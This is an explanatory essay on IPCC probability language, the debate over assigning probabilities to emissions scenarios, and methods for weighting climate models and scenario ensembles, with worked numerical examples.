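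Pathways in C1 have a more than 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100 with little or no overshoot. Those in C2 have a more than 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after a larger overshoot. C3 pathways have a more than 67% chance of staying below 2°C throughout the century, while for C4 pathways that chance is more than 50% but no more than 67%. Pathways in C5, C6 and C7 have a more than 50% chance of staying below 2.5, 3 and 4°C respectively, and don't qualify for a lower-numbered category. Pathways in C8 have at least a 50% chance of exceeding 4°C.

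These probabilities come from simplified climate models that run quickly enough to handle more than a thousand pathways. Researchers run such a model hundreds of times for each pathway, varying uncertain properties such as climate sensitivity. If warming stays below 2°C in 420 of 600 runs, the pathway has a probability of 70% and could go into C3. If it does so in 330 runs, the probability is 55% and the pathway belongs in C4. All 600 runs use the same emissions, so the 70% doesn't account for the chance that governments abandon the policies the pathway depends on.

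The percentage in "C3: 2°C (>67%)" is the chance of staying below 2°C if emissions follow a pathway in that category, not the chance that the world will stay below 2°C. The eight categories are mutually exclusive, yet their minimum probabilities add up to more than 400%, so these cannot be the probabilities of the categories themselves. The number of pathways in a category doesn't show how likely it is either. C3 has 311 pathways and C8 has 29, but this mostly reflects which questions modellers chose to study.

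### How readers understand the terms

In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how members of the public in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, interpreted IPCC statements. Chen and colleagues put the total at 10,792 responses. People's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", even when they had the IPCC's definitions to consult.

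Some of this is bound to happen at the ends of a scale, because a reader who misjudges a term like "very likely", which means 90 to 100%, can only err downwards. The consequences are still serious. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks the chance of the outcome not happening is 30%, at least three times the intended chance.

Printing the percentages beside the words helped, but most people still misinterpreted the terms. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, an American news report on the study, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does when they saw only the words, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. The numbers also helped readers distinguish between the terms. In earlier research with Americans, Budescu found that interpretations varied with people's politics and their views on climate change, but the benefit of adding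 numbers did not.

Translation makes the IPCC's terms even harder to interpret correctly. *Lost in translation* found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions and Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more. People also tend to read a wide range as a sign that scientists know little. They might therefore trust the 2.5 to 4°C range for climate sensitivity more than the 2 to 5°C range, although the wider one is more likely to contain the true value.

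Budescu (2016) proposed to an IPCC meeting on communication that authors be allowed to print narrower probability ranges when the evidence supports them. In his example, "likely" would mean 60 to 85% by default, and a team with better data could write "likely (65%–75%)". The panel's authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted one who wanted the IPCC to consider the 2014 study carefully. Another replied that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms, since people who misread a term rarely know that they have.

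The Sixth Assessment kept the old format. Chen and colleagues say that including numbers every time is impractical, but they don't explain why. They are more hopeful about replacing negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small chance", but that proposal came too late for them to adopt.

### Do "likely" things happen as often as they should?

Chen and colleagues compare earlier projections of global temperature with later observations and find them broadly consistent. They rate this finding "limited evidence, high agreement". The finding is encouraging, but it tests the temperature projections and not the likelihood scale. Checking the scale's calibration would require counting what share of "likely" statements came true.

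A count of how many "likely" statements came true would be hard to interpret. Because "likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, success rates of 70% and 98% would both fit the definition. Only a rate well below 66% would suggest overconfidence, and small samples can produce low rates by chance. If 20 independent statements each had a probability of exactly 66%, nine or fewer would come true about 4% of the time. Climate statements are also not independent, since an error about climate sensitivity could make many of them fail together. Some concern the causes of past changes, such as the retreat of glaciers, and no future event will settle them directly.

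Conditional projections are also hard to check, because nobody can observe the warming under SSP5-8.5 if emissions follow another course. Climate researchers can partly get around this by using physical models that link emissions to temperature. Earlier projections match observations better once researchers correct for the difference between assumed and actual heating. Someone who forecast unemployment assuming rapid AI progress would have no comparably well-tested model for correcting the forecast if progress turned out to be slow.

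## The dispute over giving emissions scenarios probabilities

The IPCC's practice of publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities goes back to its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which described all 40 of its scenarios as "equally sound" and denied that any was a "best guess". Within a year, climate researchers were arguing in *Nature* about the decision to omit probabilities, and they still disagree about it.

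### Forty scenarios and a warning

Six modelling teams built the SRES scenarios on four storylines. A1 describes a world of global markets, rapid growth and new technology. A2 describes a divided world with a large population and slower progress. In B1, countries cooperate and move towards services and clean technology, and B2 describes a world that relies on local solutions. None of the storylines includes new policies to limit climate change. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that the scenarios' results ranged from a fivefold increase in yearly carbon dioxide emissions over a century to a fall below the then-current level.

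The IPCC also collected scenarios from earlier research in a database and plotted the SRES set against their median and their 5th and 95th percentiles. It warned that these statistics "do not imply probability of occurrence", so emissions did not necessarily have a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. It noted that, for example, many studies may have used the same older scenario, IS92a, as their reference. If 50 teams make small changes to one set of assumptions, their results will cluster together but provide little more evidence than the original scenario.

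The storylines were also a poor guide to emissions. One A1 scenario and one B2 scenario had almost the same emissions in 2100, about 13.5 and 13.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, although they describe very different worlds. The A1 scenarios alone ranged from just above the 10th percentile of the database to the 95th, so a planner would have learned little about emissions even from a reliable probability for A1.

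### The exchange in *Nature*

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that if experts gave no probabilities, policymakers and other users would make up their own, and these would be worse. He later added that it is useless to tell policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth without telling them how likely that is. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two members of the SRES team, replied that emissions depend on social systems, which differ fundamentally from natural ones, and that experts have no sound basis for giving odds on them. Pittock, Jones and Mitchell then took Schneider's side in a letter titled "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change" (cited in Risbey 2004, *Agency and the Assignment of Probabilities to Greenhouse Emissions Scenarios*).

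Schneider's prediction about users came true the same year, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave each of 35 SRES scenarios the same probability to calculate probabilities for future warming. "Equally sound" describes how well the scenarios were made, not how likely they are. As with the British AI scenarios, equal weights also make the probabilities depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The SRES teams had sorted their scenarios into seven groups, four of them in the A1 storyline, so A1 gets 57% if the seven groups have equal weights and 25% if the four storylines do. At a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, the IPCC merged two of the A1 groups for its summary, which would lower the 57% to 50% without any new evidence about the future.

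Schneider's other claim, that experts would do better, is harder to test. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, surveyed researchers who develop or use emissions scenarios. The respondents compared six ranges of emissions for 2100, two at a time, and judged how much more likely one was than the other. Ho and colleagues used each person's answers to calculate a probability for every range, so respondents didn't have to make the numbers add up to 1 themselves.

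Most of the experts clearly rejected equal probabilities, but they disagreed with each other. In the first of three studies, which assumed mild climate policies at best, the 38 experts' median estimates had a middle value of 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The middle half of those estimates spanned 37 billion tonnes, about as much as the world now emits each year from fossil fuels. Six computer models that Ho and colleagues used for comparison gave higher figures. Their typical median was 87 billion tonnes, compared with 58 billion for the experts across all three studies. A user would therefore get quite different odds from the models and the experts, and nobody will know until 2100 which were closer. Some of the people invited refused to answer because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities at all.

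### Do planners need the odds?

Coastal defences illustrate the planning argument. Ho and colleagues point out that engineers often design them for a flood with about a 1% chance of happening each year, and that this chance depends heavily on the highest sea-level projections, which can depend on the highest emissions. Suppose a sea wall's chance of failing must stay below 1% a year, and that it is 0.5% under every scenario except the highest, where it is 5%. If the highest scenario has a probability of 1%, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.55%, and the wall is high enough. If that scenario has a probability of 20%, the risk is 1.4% and the wall is too low.

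The planner doesn't need a precise probability, however. The wall fails to meet the limit once the highest scenario's probability exceeds about 11%, so a planner who is sure the probability is below 5% can build the wall without deciding between 1% and 4%. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) recommend starting with the available policies instead of the probabilities, looking for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, and then asking how probable a bad future would have to be to justify a different choice.

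Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for quantities such as climate sensitivity, where researchers can compare models with measurements. They object to using them under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values to apply. They warn that decision-makers tend to believe the probabilities that suit their priorities and to treat any published distribution as a fact about the future. This somewhat weakens Schneider's case, because a minister who would otherwise have invented odds to suit a policy may instead choose an expert whose odds support it.

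Dessai and Hulme (2004) conclude in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* that whether planners need probabilities depends on the decision. Investors have a stronger case than most for using probabilities, because an asset's price depends on its expected future income, which can't be calculated without them.

### Choices and combinations

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that emissions depend on what people choose, but choices can still have probabilities. The world's population results from billions of decisions about having children, yet demographers published probabilistic projections of it in 2001, which O'Neill used. Schneider replied to Grübler and Nakicenovic that experts on natural systems also have to estimate things they can't measure. His reply is only partly convincing, because physical laws will be the same in 2100, but the political institutions that shape emissions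 may not be.

The argument from choice is stronger when the person asking for the odds is also the one choosing. A large country deciding whether to tax carbon wants to know what would happen with the tax and without it. A forecast that it will probably reject the tax doesn't help it decide. A coastal town has almost no influence on world emissions, so it can reasonably forecast other people's climate policies.

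Grübler and Nakicenovic also thought the task was infeasible. Emissions depend on many interacting factors, including population, economic growth, technology, farming and diets. With just ten factors, an expert would need to say how the two factors in each of 45 pairs move together. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that the attempt would replace honest uncertainty with "spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion".

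Asking experts about emissions directly, as Ho and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The experts then have to account for all the interactions in their heads, and a reader can't check how they did it. Modellers who specify each factor separately make their assumptions visible, but they may combine values that are unlikely to occur together. For instance, the six-model comparison treated population and economic growth as unrelated, which Ho and colleagues suggest may have made its ranges too wide.

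### When a probability changes what it predicts

Publishing a probability of high emissions could lead governments to cut emissions, whereas a rain forecast has no effect on the rain. Researchers call this effect of a forecast on its own outcome reflexivity. Dessai and Hulme consider reflexive behaviour "largely intractable" for prediction.

Suppose that once experts publish a probability p of high emissions, the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. If they publish 60%, governments do more to cut emissions and the true probability falls to 30%. If they then publish 30%, governments do less and it rises to 45%. Only 40%, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p, stays correct after publication, so experts who knew how governments would respond could publish a figure that accounted for the response.

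Sometimes no published probability can be accurate, because governments respond to it. For example, if governments will pass a strict law only when the published probability is at least 50%, and the law would cut the true probability from 70% to 20%, any figure below 50% is too low and any figure of 50% or more is too high. If their response changes gradually with the published figure, at least one figure is always accurate, but in practice nobody knows how governments will respond.

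Publishing a probability can change policy and so alter the outcome being forecast, but a frightening scenario published without a probability can do the same. World emissions depend on so many people that one research group's estimate will rarely change them much. The problem could be worse for AI, where a few companies and governments make many of the important decisions. *AI 2027* describes the theft of an AI company's most advanced system. If a widely read forecast gave such a theft a high probability, the company might improve its security and prevent it. The forecast would then look wrong even if the probability had been right when it was published.

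### Probabilities within a storyline

As a compromise, O'Neill proposed leaving the storylines without probabilities but estimating probabilities for what would happen within each one. For example, global economic growth is hard to predict without knowing whether trade barriers will rise or fall. If a storyline specifies that they fall, the range of reasonable growth rates should be narrower.

In *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) applied this idea to the whole energy system. They used TIMER, a model that simulates energy demand and investment in 17 world regions. An earlier study, which included a two-day expert workshop, had identified the most important uncertain inputs. For each SRES storyline, the researchers chose ranges for these inputs that fitted the story. For example, they could combine fast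 economic growth with rapid technical progress and an earlier fall in birth rates. They then drew random values from the ranges and ran the model 750 times.

Without climate policy, estimated total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Income growth, population, energy demand, oil resources and preferences for particular fuels contributed most to the spread, and their importance varied with the storyline. Like the Sixth Assessment's warming projections, the range has no overall probability, because the researchers did not assign probabilities to the storylines.

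The method also depends on how much a storyline rules out. The original A1 scenarios covered most of the range of emissions in the literature, so knowing that the world would follow A1 hardly narrowed the possibilities. Conditions that narrow the range of emissions more, such as a particular climate policy, should work better. Ho and colleagues asked 18 experts about emissions in a world with mild climate policies and in one that carried out the Paris Agreement. Sixteen expected lower emissions under the Paris Agreement, though they disagreed about the amounts. Conditioning on a policy also avoids much of the reflexivity problem, since the forecaster takes the government's response as given. A forecaster could likewise estimate how fast AI will advance if countries agree to limit the computing power used for training, without estimating how likely such an agreement is.

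### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate researchers replaced the SRES scenarios with four "representative concentration pathways". The highest was RCP8.5, which was later replaced by SSP5-8.5, the very high scenario in the Sixth Assessment. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four whose developers assumed no effort to limit emissions, so researchers comparing the world with and without climate policy would naturally use it to represent the world without.

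Ho and colleagues note that climate researchers use "baseline scenario" to mean both a scenario without new climate policies and a middle course on which current trends continue. A reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake the highest pathway for the one the world is on. Many studies and news reports described RCP8.5, the highest pathway, as "business as usual", and it had no published probability that might have prevented this mistake.

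Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use in *Nature* in 2020. They argued that RCP8.5 had become increasingly implausible, partly because it required a huge expansion of coal, and that researchers should assign probabilities to scenarios. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. That is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways begin close together and separate later.

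A better defence of RCP8.5 is that planners need to know what severe warming would do, whatever its probability, and that lower emissions might also cause severe warming if the climate turned out to be very sensitive. This justifies studying the pathway but not calling it business as usual. Proposals for a single set of best-estimate probabilities are risky in a different way, because planners who trust those probabilities may face costly changes if the world takes another course.

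In a 2021 IPCC chapter, Chen and colleagues followed the panel's rule of attaching no likelihood to scenarios, but they reported that researchers considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 unlikely because of recent developments in the energy sector.

The experts whom Ho and colleagues surveyed in 2016 and 2017 had also expected lower emissions. Under mild climate policies, only 5% of them had a median estimate within the range that models gave for SSP5, the storyline behind SSP5-8.5, and none had a higher one. That 5% is a share of experts, not the probability they gave to such emissions. An expert whose median was 60 billion tonnes a year could still think there was a 10% chance of more than 104 billion, the bottom of the SSP5 range.

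### The scenarios for the next assessment

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the new set of scenarios that the next IPCC assessment will use. Its lead author, Detlef van Vuuren, also published the 2008 estimates within storylines and worked on the 2019 survey.

| Scenario | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| High | Countries weaken or abandon climate policies, and emissions are as high as plausible |
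| High-to-Low | Much the same until mid-century, then deep cuts to net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger action comes late, with net-zero carbon dioxide around 2100 |
| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible and returns below it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more, then large-scale carbon removal lowers it |

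SSP5-8.5 has no direct successor. Van Vuuren and colleagues call its emissions "implausible" given the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. In their new set, the highest emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. Preliminary estimates of warming by then range from around 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C. However, *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modelling consortium IAMC, says warming could still exceed 4°C because of uncertainty about the climate.

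They also try to prevent the old misreading. The High scenario assumes a sharp break with current trends, for example through resurgent nationalism, public opposition to wind farms or shortages of battery materials. They write that it is neither business as usual nor the standard for measuring the effect of policy, and they don't present the Medium scenario as the most likely one.

The new set still has no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that methods for producing them require subjective judgements that many researchers don't share, and they leave the question to later research. But they expect people to consider scenarios at the edges of the range less likely than those in the middle. They also define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", so calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is a rough probability judgement. They don't say how small a probability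 has to be to count as negligible. A reader who puts the limit at 5% and one who puts it at 0.1% will draw different conclusions about how safe it is to ignore SSP5-8.5.

Their judgements of plausibility also depend on the artificial assumption that climate change does not damage the economy. All seven scenarios leave out this damage because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate it and would otherwise count it twice. The omission matters most for the High scenario, in which the damage would be greatest.

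The change soon became a political issue. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster quote a post in which the president of the United States said that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The scenarios come from a project of the World Climate Research Programme, not from the IPCC, and RCP8.5 was never a forecast. A pathway that was plausible in 2011 can also become implausible by 2026 if solar power gets much cheaper. Climate policy is one reason RCP8.5's emissions became implausible, and warnings based on the scenario may have helped bring about that policy. If so, this is a case of reflexivity, though nobody has a way to measure the size of the effect.

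### Methods that produce numbers

Some researchers have estimated how likely the scenarios are. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, by Huard and colleagues, compares the standard pathways with simulations from integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy use and emissions. Modellers had run each model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions. Most climate models start from the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, so Huard and colleagues used emissions calculated with climate models to be compatible with each pathway's concentrations. If more simulations come close to one pathway's emissions than to another's, the first pathway is more likely.

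Huard and colleagues estimated how likely the pathways are using five sets of simulations from four models. The results suggested that SSP5-8.5 is unlikely in the second half of the century, but the models did not agree on which pathway is most likely. Huard and colleagues caution that the sample of models was small and that the models covered different sources of emissions. The results also depend on the probabilities the modellers gave their inputs, so the method still involves subjective judgement, but at an earlier stage.

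*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025), a study from the EDHEC Climate Institute, concentrates on climate policy. Its first method starts with economists' published views on how heavily governments should tax carbon, then corrects for the fact that for about half a century actual policy has been much weaker than economists recommend. It also limits how fast the world could cut emissions. One limit is that countries are very unlikely to spend a larger share of their income on cutting emissions than they now spend on health care, which is 8 to 10% worldwide.

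The second method keeps those limits but leaves out the economists' advice. It uses the current price of emission permits as a measure of actual policy and then applies the principle of maximum entropy. This means choosing the probabilities p that maximize −Σ p ln p while fitting the known facts, so that they contain no other information. With no facts to fit, the probabilities are equal. If policy can have a strength of 0, 1 or 2, and the only known fact is that the average strength is 4/7, the three probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The results still depend on how one divides the possibilities, as they did when Wigley and Raper gave the SRES scenarios equal weights.

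The two methods gave similar results. The median warming in 2100 is about 2.75°C, and the probability of more than 3°C is about 35 to 40%. The probability of limiting warming to 1.5°C is at most a few per cent. Rebonato and colleagues report that halving or nearly doubling the permit price changed the results relatively little.

That is reassuring about one input, but the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same limits on spending and technology and the same model of the climate and the economy. An error in any of these would affect both. Both methods also rely on past or present policy as a guide to the future, which a sudden change of policy in either direction could make useless. Rebonato and colleagues do state their assumptions, so a reader who thinks governments will spend more than 10% of income on cutting emissions can change that limit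 and recalculate the probabilities.

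## How climate researchers weight models and scenarios

Rebonato, Huard and their colleagues tried to calculate how likely each emissions pathway is. Most climate researchers instead gather many model runs or scenarios, decide how much each should count, and report the median or range of the collection. A credibility weight is a number for how much a scenario, model or expert should count in such a summary. Readers easily confuse these weights with probabilities because both often lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

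### Collections that nobody designed

An ensemble is a group of model runs or scenarios that researchers analyse together. An ensemble of opportunity consists of whatever runs or scenarios were available, and nobody chose them to represent anything.

Research teams volunteered 2,304 global scenarios for the database behind the Sixth Assessment's categories C1 to C8. The IPCC checked them against recent emissions and energy data, estimated the warming each would cause, and ended up with 1,202. Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, found that more than 50 models had contributed scenarios, but only 13 had any in the final set, and four of those supplied two thirds of it.

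The imbalance is also large in C1, the category for limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Of its 97 scenarios, 41 come from the REMIND model and 20 from MESSAGE. Grouped by study, 25 of the 97 come from ENGAGE, which used several models. When one model supplies so many of the scenarios, their median can be a poor guide to what models in general project.

The philosopher Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, attributes these counts partly to a decision about neutrality. The IPCC commissioned the scenarios it published in 2000. At a workshop in 2005, participants saw a potential conflict of interest in having the same body create and assess scenarios, especially as many modellers also worked on its reports. The IPCC then stopped commissioning scenarios and now only assesses those that others submit, with no limit on the number from one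 model. It therefore does not have to decide whose scenarios deserve attention, but the teams that submit the most have the most influence on the statistics.

Physical climate modelers have a milder version of the problem because their models all run the same few scenarios. They were also the first to develop formal weights.

### A formula for weighting climate models

Climate researchers traditionally gave each model equal weight, a practice they call model democracy. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017) lists four assumptions behind it: that the models are reasonably independent, that they are equally plausible, that they scatter around the truth, and that their spread matches the real uncertainty. None of these strictly holds. Many models share ideas or large pieces of code, and some reproduce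 today's climate much worse than others. All of them may have the same flaw, which could make their spread too narrow. The spread could also be too wide if the collection includes a hopeless model (the paper gives the example of a model of Venus).

Their alternative raises a model's weight if it fits observations and lowers it if it resembles other models:

w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²)]

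Here w_i is the weight of model i. D_i is the distance between that model's results and observations, and S_ij is the distance between its results and those of another model, j. Both distances are root-mean-square differences, meaning the square root of the average squared difference. The sum Σ runs over the other M − 1 models, where M is the total number of models. The constant σ_D sets how quickly a poor fit lowers the weight, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The last step is to divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

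The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly and approaches 0 as the fit gets worse. The denominator counts how many times the model effectively appears in the ensemble, and is about 1 if there are no similar models. If two models are identical, S_ij is 0 and exp(0) adds 1 to the denominator, making it 2, so each model gets half the weight it would get alone. Adding a copy of an existing model therefore doesn't change the result.

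Suppose an ensemble has three models, A, B and C, where A and B are copies of each other and C is unlike either. If all three fit the observations equally well, A and B get 25% of the weight each and C gets 50%. Suppose instead that A and B are 0.5 σ_D away from the observations and C is 1.5 σ_D away. The numerator is then exp(−0.25), or 0.78, for A and B, and exp(−2.25), or 0.11, for C. After halving the values for A and B because they are duplicates, and dividing each value by the total, A and B get 44% each and C gets 12%.

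The result depends on σ_D. A very large value gives all models nearly equal weight, while a very small value gives nearly all the weight to a few. Knutti and colleagues chose their value with a test that treats each model in turn as the truth. They weight the remaining models by how well they match that model's simulated past, then check whether its simulated future falls within the 5–95% range of the weighted forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, this should happen about 90% of the time. The test ruled out values of σ_D below 0.37. When they allowed only one model per institution, so that near-copies couldn't help predict each other, the minimum rose to 0.57 and the uncertainty ranges became about 20% wider.

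Passing this test is necessary but doesn't prove much about the real world, because the test would miss a mistake that all the models share. Holding back recent observations would be a better check, but Knutti and colleagues explain that this is rarely possible, since older records are short and poor and modellers have already used the newer ones to build their models.

They applied the formula to Arctic sea ice in September, when the ice is at its minimum. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now, so weighting them equally makes little sense. The weights depended on four measures: the average extent of the ice, its trend, monthly temperatures and their year-to-year variability. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the weighted models projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a very likely range from zero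 to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion.

Sea ice also shows how weighting can go wrong. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment had selected models for the same purpose, and later research found that natural fluctuations had affected the choice. Chance can make a model match thirty years of shrinking ice, or make a good model miss it. Another worry is that as independent models get closer to the truth, they also get closer to each other, so the formula will treat them as partial copies. Knutti and colleagues found that this mattered little in their case, because most models were much further from the observations than near-copies were from each other.

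They also point out that a model that simulates sea ice well may simulate tropical rain poorly, so the weights have to change with the question. If researchers choose measures unrelated to the question, the weights are effectively random, which does little harm in a large ensemble but can distort the results of a small one.

### Models that warm too fast

The CMIP6 models, which teams ran for the Sixth Assessment, projected more warming than the previous generation. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 04*, its chapter on the future global climate, attributes about half of the increase to more models with high climate sensitivity and the other half to stronger heating in scenarios nominally comparable to the old ones. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, stressed that by no means all of the new models ran hot. But the spread of their sensitivities was much wider than the range the IPCC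 had worked out from all the evidence.

For global temperature, the IPCC therefore constrained the models with observations instead of using the raw ensemble. It applied methods from three publications and averaged the resulting ranges. It also ran a simple climate model using the IPCC's own estimates of climate sensitivity. The table compares the raw model ranges with the assessed ranges for 2081–2100, both relative to the late nineteenth century.

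| Scenario | Raw models, 5–95% range | Assessed very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 1.0–2.2°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.3–2.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.1–4.0°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | 2.8–5.5°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 3.6–6.5°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

Weighting the models hardly changes the lower ends of the projected warming ranges but reduces the upper ends by 0.4 to 0.9°C. Counting every model equally would have exaggerated the risk of extreme warming.

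RealClimate concluded that the report had "finally buried" model democracy, in which each model gets one vote. That is true for global temperature and quantities that rise and fall with it. For much else, including rainfall over land and atmospheric circulation, the IPCC found no robust way to constrain the models, and it wrote that no universal, robust weighting method was available. It relied instead on the raw ensemble and expert judgement. By default, it treated the range covering the middle 90% of models as a "likely" range, with a probability of only about 66%, because the models might all be missing something.

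This was difficult for researchers who study the effects of warming, because they often need data on daily extremes or local rainfall, which they can only get from individual models, including the hot ones. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* describes the problem. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by the same authors, proposes some simple remedies and urges other researchers to follow the IPCC in taking account of how well models reproduce other evidence.

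### Relevance, quality and diversity

Emissions scenarios are harder to weight than climate models. Researchers can compare a climate model's simulation of the past with a century of thermometer readings, but they have no agreed way to measure the performance of the integrated assessment models that produce emissions scenarios. The scenarios also answer different questions. One team may ask what a 1.5°C limit would cost and another what happens if solar power keeps getting cheaper, so their results can differ without the teams disagreeing.

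Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, adapted the climate modellers' approach. They give scenario i the weight

gw_i = R(i) × Q(i) / D(i)

R(i) is the relevance of scenario i and Q(i) is its quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1. D(i) measures how much scenario i repeats others. It is 1 for a scenario unlike any other and grows with every near-copy.

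Earlier assessments made such decisions case by case, in effect giving every scenario a weight of 1 or 0. For instance, the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions hardly differed, but kept them for other purposes. The new formula allows weights in between and requires researchers to state their reasons.

A scenario's relevance depends on the question. In their main analysis, Beath and colleagues gave a scenario a relevance of 1 if it belonged to the temperature category they were studying and 0 if it didn't. They also offer a version in which relevance falls gradually as a scenario moves further past a threshold ϑ. If m is the scenario's value, its relevance is exp(−[α(m − ϑ)/ϑ]^β), where α and β control how steeply relevance falls. With ϑ = 1.5°C, α = 10 and β = 2, a scenario that reaches 1.6°C has a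 relevance of 0.64 and one that reaches 1.8°C has a relevance of 0.02. Researchers can also use relevance to express a preference for certain technologies, provided they say so.

Quality concerns how well the team carried out the modelling. The Sixth Assessment required a scenario's carbon dioxide emissions for 2019 to be within 40% of the actual figure, so a scenario 39% off counted fully and one 41% off didn't count at all. Beath and colleagues replace this cutoff with a gradual penalty. For each check, they divide the scenario's error by the spread of errors across the ensemble to get d, then calculate exp(−d²), which is 1 for a perfect match. Their general formula multiplies the results of the checks, so a complete failure on one gives the scenario a weight of zero. In their application they add the results instead, so a single failure reduces the weight less.

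The similarity measure extends the bottom of the climate formula to several variables:

D(i) = 1 + Σ b_n × exp(−S_n²/σ_n²)

The sum runs over every other scenario and every variable n. S_n is the root-mean-square difference between the two scenarios' values for that variable over time, and b_n is the variable's importance. The b's add up to 1. The constant σ_n is a "radius of similarity", which for carbon dioxide is 2.75 billion tonnes a year. Two scenarios whose emissions typically differ by that much have a similarity of 0.37 on this variable, and two that differ by twice as much have a similarity of 0.02.

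Beath and colleagues started with 15 variables covering emissions, the economy, energy and methods of cutting emissions. Some of these move together, as coal use and carbon dioxide do, so they kept eight and gave each an importance of 1/8. To set the radius, they looked at how much different models' results differ for the same scenario. They then tried a range of values and picked one that gave the scenarios clearly different weights on all the variables. This is a sensible way to make the method work, but it uses no evidence about which futures are likely.

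Suppose an ensemble has four scenarios, all relevant and of equal quality. Three are almost identical and reach net-zero emissions in 2090, while the fourth is quite different and reaches them in 2060. The plain mean is 2082.5. If the three are close enough to count as copies, each has a D of 3 and a weight of 1/3, so together they weigh as much as the fourth, and the weighted mean is 2075. If the similarity between each pair of the three is 0.8 instead, each has a D of 2.6 and the weighted mean is about 2076.

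The median is much less stable. Beath and colleagues define it as the earliest value by which at least half of the total weight has accumulated. When the three count as exact copies, the 2060 scenario has exactly half the weight, so the median is 2060. At a similarity of 0.8, that scenario has only 46% of the weight, and the median jumps to 2090. A small change in weights can move a median by decades if no scenarios lie in between.

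### When 1.5°C scenarios reach net zero

Something similar happened to an important IPCC figure, the year when greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero. Emissions reach net zero when people remove as much from the air as they put in. In the median C1 scenario, carbon dioxide reaches net zero around 2052. Greenhouse gases as a whole take much longer, because removal must also make up for methane and other gases. When Beath and colleagues weighted the C1 scenarios by diversity alone, the median year for net-zero greenhouse gases moved from 2098 to 2088. The median year for carbon dioxide moved by less than a year.

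The ten-year shift is less important for climate policy than it sounds, because it owes much to where the median happened to lie. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net-zero greenhouse gases this century, and the median is the 49th to do so, in a stretch with few others nearby. Among those 50 alone, weighting moved the median only from 2071 to 2068.

Sognnaes and Peters had already found the figure to be fragile by counting the same 97 scenarios in other ways and by leaving out one model or study at a time.

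| How the scenarios count | Median year of net-zero greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
| Each scenario equally | 2098 |
| Each study equally | 2085 |
| Each model equally | After 2100 |
| By diversity (Beath and colleagues) | 2088 |
| Each scenario equally, without REMIND | After 2100 |
| Each scenario equally, without MESSAGE | 2086 |
| Each scenario equally, without ENGAGE | 2084 |

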